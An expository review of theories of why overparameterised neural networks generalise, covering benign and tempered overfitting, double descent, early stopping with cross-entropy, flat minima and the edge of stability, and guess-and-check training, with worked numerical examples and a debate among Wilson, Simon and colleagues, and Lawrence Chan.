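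A bound calculated after training can guarantee that a network generalises well without explaining why training found it. Some explanations rely on properties of the data and the model that may make a perfect fit to the training data harmless. Others attribute generalisation to the optimiser. A more radical proposal is that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise outnumber those that don't so heavily that almost any fitting method would find one.

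### Noise hidden in many weak directions

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when linear regression can fit noisy data perfectly without harming its predictions on new data. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the loss is the squared error. When there are more coordinates than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. They analysed the shortest of these, the minimum-norm solution.

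Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs have 10 strong coordinates, each with variance 1, and 100,000 weak coordinates, each with variance 0.0001. The correct answer depends only on the strong coordinates. The labels contain noise of variance 1, so no model can have an expected test error below 1.

1. The weak coordinates of example i form a vector z(i) with a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, because there are a hundred times more weak coordinates than examples.
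2. Whatever the strong weights are, they leave some error r(i) on example i. The shortest weak weights that cancel all these errors are roughly v = [r(1)z(1) + … + r(1,000)z(1,000)]/10. The squared length of v is the sum of all the r(i)², divided by 10.
3. The minimum-norm solution therefore picks the strong weights w that minimise |w|² plus the sum of r(i)²/10. This is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the squared error. With 1,000 examples, the penalty shrinks the strong weights by only about 1 per cent.
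4. The weak coordinates of a new example are unrelated to v, so they add a random error of variance 0.0001 × |v|², or about 0.01. Estimating ten strong weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds about another 0.01.

The training error is zero and the test error is about 1.02, very close to the best possible value. The weak weights fit all the noise in the training labels but hardly affect predictions on new inputs.

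This works only if the weak coordinates greatly outnumber the examples and their total variance is small compared with the number of examples. If each weak coordinate had a variance of 0.1, the total would be 10,000 and the strong weights would shrink by 91 per cent.

Bartlett's general condition uses the variances λ(1) ≥ λ(2) ≥ … of the inputs along their principal directions. For any k, two quantities measure how many directions remain, in effect, beyond the first k:

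r(k) = [λ(k+1) + λ(k+2) + …]/λ(k+1)

R(k) = [λ(k+1) + λ(k+2) + …]²/[λ(k+1)² + λ(k+2)² + …]

Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a certain constant times the number of examples n. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

σ²·[k*/n + n/R(k*)]

to the test error. Overfitting is benign if both fractions approach zero as n grows, and if r(0)/n does too, which keeps the strong weights from shrinking. In the example, k* is 10, R(k*) is 100,000 and r(0) is 20, so the three ratios are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02.

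If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, very few patterns of variance satisfy this condition. Among variances of the form 1/(k^α·ln^β(k+1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 do, so their sum is only just finite. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution if it starts with all weights at zero. Each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the weights never gain a component perpendicular to all of them. Every other exact fit is the minimum-norm solution plus such a component. The added component doesn't change the training predictions, but it can make predictions on new data much worse.

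This preference helps only if it suits the data. If the correct answer depended on one of the weak coordinates, the minimum-norm solution would give that coordinate about 1 per cent of the correct weight and treat the rest of its effect as noise.

Bartlett and colleagues present their theorem as a step towards understanding deep networks. Very wide networks can behave like linear models with very many fixed features, but those features do not satisfy the theorem's independence assumptions. Extending the result to deep networks was an open problem when they wrote.

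### Double descent

Weak directions increase test error the most when there are about as many of them as training examples. To isolate the effect of noise, suppose the labels are pure noise with variance 1 and each input has p independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1. With n training examples, fitting the noise adds an expected p/(n − p − 1) to the test error if p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1. The table gives the values for n = 1,000.

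| Coordinates | Added test error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

With about 1,000 coordinates, the model can only just fit every label. Some combinations of coordinates hardly vary within the sample, so fitting noise along them takes very large weights. With more coordinates, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the shortest of them is much shorter than the one needed near 1,000.

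In a problem with real signal, the first few useful coordinates lower the test error. The error then rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, long before it became known as a puzzle about deep learning. Wilson also reports that the test cross-entropy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 shows double descent as the layers get wider.

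More data can also increase the error. With 1,000 coordinates, going from 500 to 900 examples raises the added error from 1.0 to 9.1, because it brings the model closer to the peak. Preetum Nakkiran analysed this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) cites later work in which the error curve can have any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learning method's inductive bias.

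The double descent peak may never appear when a network is trained in the usual way. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is not expected when training stops early, which may be why studies of how language models scale generally do not find it. The paper also warns that the number of weights may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models. Double descent therefore shows that counting weights is a bad guide to overfitting, but it only weakly explains why a particular large network predicts well.

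### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Bartlett's definition of benign is strict, because the test error has to approach the best possible value even though the training labels are noisy. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that most real networks trained to fit every label do not meet it. They classify learning methods by what happens to the expected test error as the training set grows without limit:

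- Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value.
- It is tempered if the error settles at a worse value that is still better than guessing or, for squared error, still finite.
- It is catastrophic if a classifier ends up no better than guessing, or if squared error grows without limit.

A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example shows tempered overfitting. If 20 per cent of the training labels in a two-class problem are wrong, it copies a wrong label about 20 per cent of the time, however many training examples there are.

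They found all three behaviours in kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from the labels of training examples, according to how similar they are to it. Each measure of similarity has a sequence of eigenvalues, which play the same role as the variances in Bartlett's problem. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, and the method fits the labels exactly, the test error approaches α times the noise variance. The formula relies on approximations from statistical physics, and simulations agreed with it.

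For the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data. With ten-dimensional data, fitting all the noise adds only 10 per cent of the noise variance to the test error. The Gaussian kernel, a smoother similarity measure, overfits catastrophically.

Experiments with ordinary networks also showed tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Test error on correctly labelled images rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not remove the effect. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, the test error of networks that fitted every label rose by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels. When training stopped at the point of lowest test error, that error fell towards zero as the dataset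 grew, even with many flipped labels.

A network can fit clean labels perfectly and still be accurate on new data. Explaining this doesn't require a theory of why fitting noise is harmless, because the labels contain hardly any noise. Fitting noisy labels perfectly does cause a lasting drop in test accuracy, and we still need to explain why the drop is so moderate.

### The difference cross-entropy makes

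Nearly all of these results concern squared error or the error rate. Squared error has a finite target, so a model can fit every label with finite weights, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows.

Suppose that 10 per cent of labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, in both the training set and new data. Test cross-entropy is lowest when the two logits differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, on every input, but a network that fits all its training labels can always lower its training loss by making the differences larger.

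Wu and colleagues showed that when a linear classifier can fit all its noisy labels, its test cross-entropy grows without limit unless training stops. This overfitting is catastrophic when measured by cross-entropy, but the same classifier's error rate may approach the best possible value. Whether overfitting is benign can therefore depend on which loss one measures.

Stopping training early avoids this, and has much the same effect as penalising large weights. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, Wu and colleagues compared the weights at each point in training with those produced by a penalty of matching strength. The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 input dimensions, suitable early stopping brought test cross-entropy and test error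 close to their best possible values, and both got worse once the classifier had fitted all the training labels.

Training of deep networks always stops after a finite time, so their test cross-entropy stays finite. There is no equivalent of Bartlett's condition for deep networks that determines when a near-perfect fit to the training data leaves test cross-entropy close to its lowest possible value.

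### Small weights and strong patterns first

In linear regression, every exact fit has zero squared error, so the preference for the minimum-norm solution comes from the optimiser. For a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy, gradient descent similarly tends towards the direction with the largest margin. Many researchers think that some preference of this kind explains why deep networks generalise.

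The clearest calculations come from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without ReLUs in between. Simon and colleagues review work showing that these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. A network with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product times the input, shows why. The strength of the pattern, s, is the value of the product that fits the data. If a and b start equal and the learning rate is very small, the product u = ab grows at the rate 2u(s − u). If u starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final size at time 1.3 for a pattern of strength 3, at time 3.5 for strength 1, and at time 23 for strength 0.1.

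If the real patterns are strong and the accidental ones are weak, a network stopped at time 10 has learned the real patterns and left out most of the accidental ones. Smaller starting weights and more layers both make the separation sharper. A network whose output is a single layer of weights times the input does not have this delay, because its weights grow at a rate that does not depend on their current size.

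For networks with ReLUs, nobody has identified the quantity that training keeps small. The length of the weight vector is a poor candidate. In Jiang's comparison of thousands of networks, those whose weights had moved further from their starting values tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning minimises the size of the weights, the length of the shortest program for the function, the size of the smallest circuit that computes it, or something else.

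### Flat minima

Another candidate is sharpness, the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most. At a flat minimum, where sharpness is low, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so PAC-Bayes bounds can have smaller penalties there.

Gradient descent cannot stay in very sharp minima. Suppose the loss along some direction is cu²/2, where u is the displacement from the minimum and c is the curvature. A step with learning rate η changes u to (1 − ηc)u. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights move away.

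In experiments with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches this limit of about 2/η, then stays there, as Simon and colleagues describe. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Doubling the learning rate η halves the limit. Small batches also push networks towards lower curvature, which may help explain why Nagarajan and Kolter got lower test errors with small batches even though the weights grew larger.

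However, sharpness can change while the network's predictions stay the same. In the two-weight network, let the loss be (ab − 1)²/2. At a = b = 1, the loss is zero and the sharpness is a² + b² = 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the loss and the function are the same, but the sharpness is about 100. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent could settle at the first point but not at the second, although both generalise equally well. The same rescaling is possible between the layers of any ReLU network.

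Cross-entropy also makes sharpness harder to interpret, because among networks that have fitted their training labels, low sharpness can simply be a sign of high confidence. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.000000002 at a margin of 20. Multiplying the logits by 4 therefore makes a linear classifier's minimum much flatter. In the earlier two-class example on confidence, it also raised the test cross-entropy from 0.11 to 0.40 nats.

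Wilson accepts the rescaling objection and adds that flatness is not the only influence on generalisation. He still rejects the idea that the connection between flatness and generalisation is a coincidence, because flat solutions are easier to compress and tend to have wider margins around their decision boundaries. This is a reason to expect flatness to help when other things are equal, but it does not give a way to compare two networks whose weights are on different scales.

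Recent theory suggests that the effect of flatness depends on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained on squared error, at points where the sharpness is at most 2/η. They used the fact that this limit restricts the size of a hidden unit's weights more tightly when more training examples activate the unit. A unit that only a few examples activate is almost unrestricted, so it can memorise their labels.

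Whether a ReLU unit can be active on just one training point depends on the geometry of the inputs. Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, and if the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, that boundary can cut off a small cap containing a single training point. Liang and colleagues construct a network that fits any labels on a sphere, including random ones, and still satisfies the sharpness limit. It needs about as many hidden units as training examples. Low sharpness alone therefore cannot guarantee good predictions, although the construction does not show that gradient descent would find this network.

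If the inputs instead fill a few flat regions of low dimension, single points are harder to cut off. For such inputs, Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2m + 4)), apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the dimension of the regions. This rate does not depend on the number of coordinates in the raw input, but it is very slow. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data if m is 1, and about 17 million times as much if m is 10. The theorem does give a reason why the same optimiser might learn shared patterns from one dataset and memorise another.

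### Networks drawn at random

If the optimiser is responsible for good generalisation, replacing it with a method that doesn't favour some solutions over others should make the results much worse. The simplest such method is guess and check, in which a program draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. The volume hypothesis is that networks found this way would generalise well, because good solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the data.

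The marginal-likelihood bound applies exactly to this procedure. But if random weights fit the training labels with probability p, finding weights that do so takes 1/p guesses on average. In the earlier example with 10,000 training examples, p was e^(−1,000), so the search would take about 10⁴³⁴ guesses. Direct experiments are therefore possible only with very small training sets or a shortcut for the search.

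*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting experimental answers to the question in its title. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent, and that it improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein later pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and widening the network helped only gradient descent.

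Alexander and colleagues looked for an answer in a problem simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements of it, given that it has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few patterns. For example, a two-by-two matrix might have 1, 2 as its first row and 3 as the first entry of its second row. If the rank is 1, the second row must be three times the first, so the missing entry is 6. Any other number would fit the three known entries equally well. The model is a product of several weight matrices, and the loss is again squared error.

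They proved that guess and check gets worse as the weight matrices get wider, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. The reason is easiest to see when there is no nonlinear function between the matrices, so that each entry of their product is a sum over the width of the network. In a very wide network with random weights, these entries behave like independent random numbers, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can generalise well in such problems, so the difference in generalisation here comes from the optimiser.

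Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches vectors far more in one direction than in any other, so it is close to rank 1. As a result, guess and check improves with depth and generalises perfectly in the limit of infinite depth. This second theorem covers only linear networks whose random weights are rescaled to keep the size of the product fixed. In the accompanying experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested.

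These theorems show that networks with random weights can be strongly biased towards simple solutions, but whether they are depends on the architecture and on the distribution of the weights. Nobody has proved a corresponding result for image classifiers trained on cross-entropy.

A related idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and simpler functions tend to have more of them. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one reader suggested that this already explains why gradient descent generalises. Others replied that the theory describes Bayesian learning, in which regions of weights count in proportion to their probability. The theory shows that very large models need not generalise poorly, but it doesn't show that gradient descent visits regions in the same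 proportions.

### Whether existing theory is already enough

Wilson argues that the puzzle is largely solved. In Wilson's view, a good learning method combines a very flexible model with a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions without excluding the others. In one demonstration, a degree-15 polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher-order terms matched or beat both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data and the complexity of the true curve. A Gaussian process, which is not a neural network, also reproduces Zhang's results on partly random CIFAR-10 labels. Wilson holds that description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds explain this behaviour.

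For neural networks, Wilson's explanation of the preference relies on volume. As a network gets larger, flat solutions take up a growing share of the weights that fit the data, so training is more likely to end at one. Wilson measures this with the effective dimensionality,

λ(1)/(λ(1) + α) + λ(2)/(λ(2) + α) + …

where the λ's are now the curvatures of the training loss and α is a chosen constant. With α = 1, a network that has ten directions of curvature 100 and a million of curvature 0.000001 has an effective dimensionality of about 11. In the ResNet-18 experiment, this number rose and then fell as the network widened, and the fall went along with the second descent in test loss.

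This case is strong in part, because the bounds are valid and distinguish true labels from random ones, and the behaviour does occur in much simpler models. The account of why training reaches simple solutions is weaker. Effective dimensionality depends on curvature, so rescaling the weights changes it. Wilson also cites Chiang's experiment as evidence that the optimiser's bias is unnecessary, which Peleg and Hein dispute. Alexander's theorem on width gives a case where enlarging the model makes random solutions worse. Why larger models seem to reach more compressible solutions is, according to Wilson, an open question. The bounds cannot answer it, because they use the measured compressibility of a trained network as an input.

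Simon and colleagues would look for the answer in the training process. They propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that predicts average behaviour instead of giving worst-case guarantees. They agree that deep learning probably has a bias towards simple functions, and they think some account based on compression will likely hold. But they want to know how the architecture, the data and the training steps produce that bias.

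Simon and colleagues' best examples are calculations that match real training runs. For several optimisers that use the full dataset at each step, theorists can closely predict how the weights move by following a smooth path down the slope of the loss plus a penalty on curvature. They can also calculate the test error of very wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where training changes each weight so little that the network behaves like a linear model. But lazy networks don't learn new features, and the theory often predicts that learning needs more data than real networks use. In the "rich" regime, where features do change, exact solutions exist only for special cases. Simon and colleagues say it is still unexplained why curvature rises and why keeping it low sometimes improves generalisation.

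Lawrence Chan, who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC, doubts that this programme will achieve as much as its title claims. In *Quick Paper Review*, a post about the paper, Chan finds the case that some theory will emerge stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful, but the paper did not convince Chan that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning. The main practical success so far is a method for transferring training settings from narrow networks to wide ones, and Chan argues that people could have found it by experiment or from a toy model. The later, more favourable post still describes an explanation of why gradient descent generalises in overparametrised networks as "far from established". Chan's rejection of the older PAC-Bayes approaches would also rule out much of Wilson's answer, but the non-vacuous bounds are evidence against so broad a rejection.

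One reader of the review argued that if sophisticated theories of learning have so little practical use for large language models, the missing part may be a theory of data, because a model can generalise only if its training data and its new tasks share some structure. Chan replied that the learner matters just as much, because a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of learning and a theory of data. Liang's theorem is a small example of how the two could fit together, since the same limit on sharpness allows memorisation on a sphere and restrains it on low-dimensional data. To apply the theorem to photographs or text, someone would have to extend it to deep networks and cross-entropy, and find out which kind of geometry those data have.
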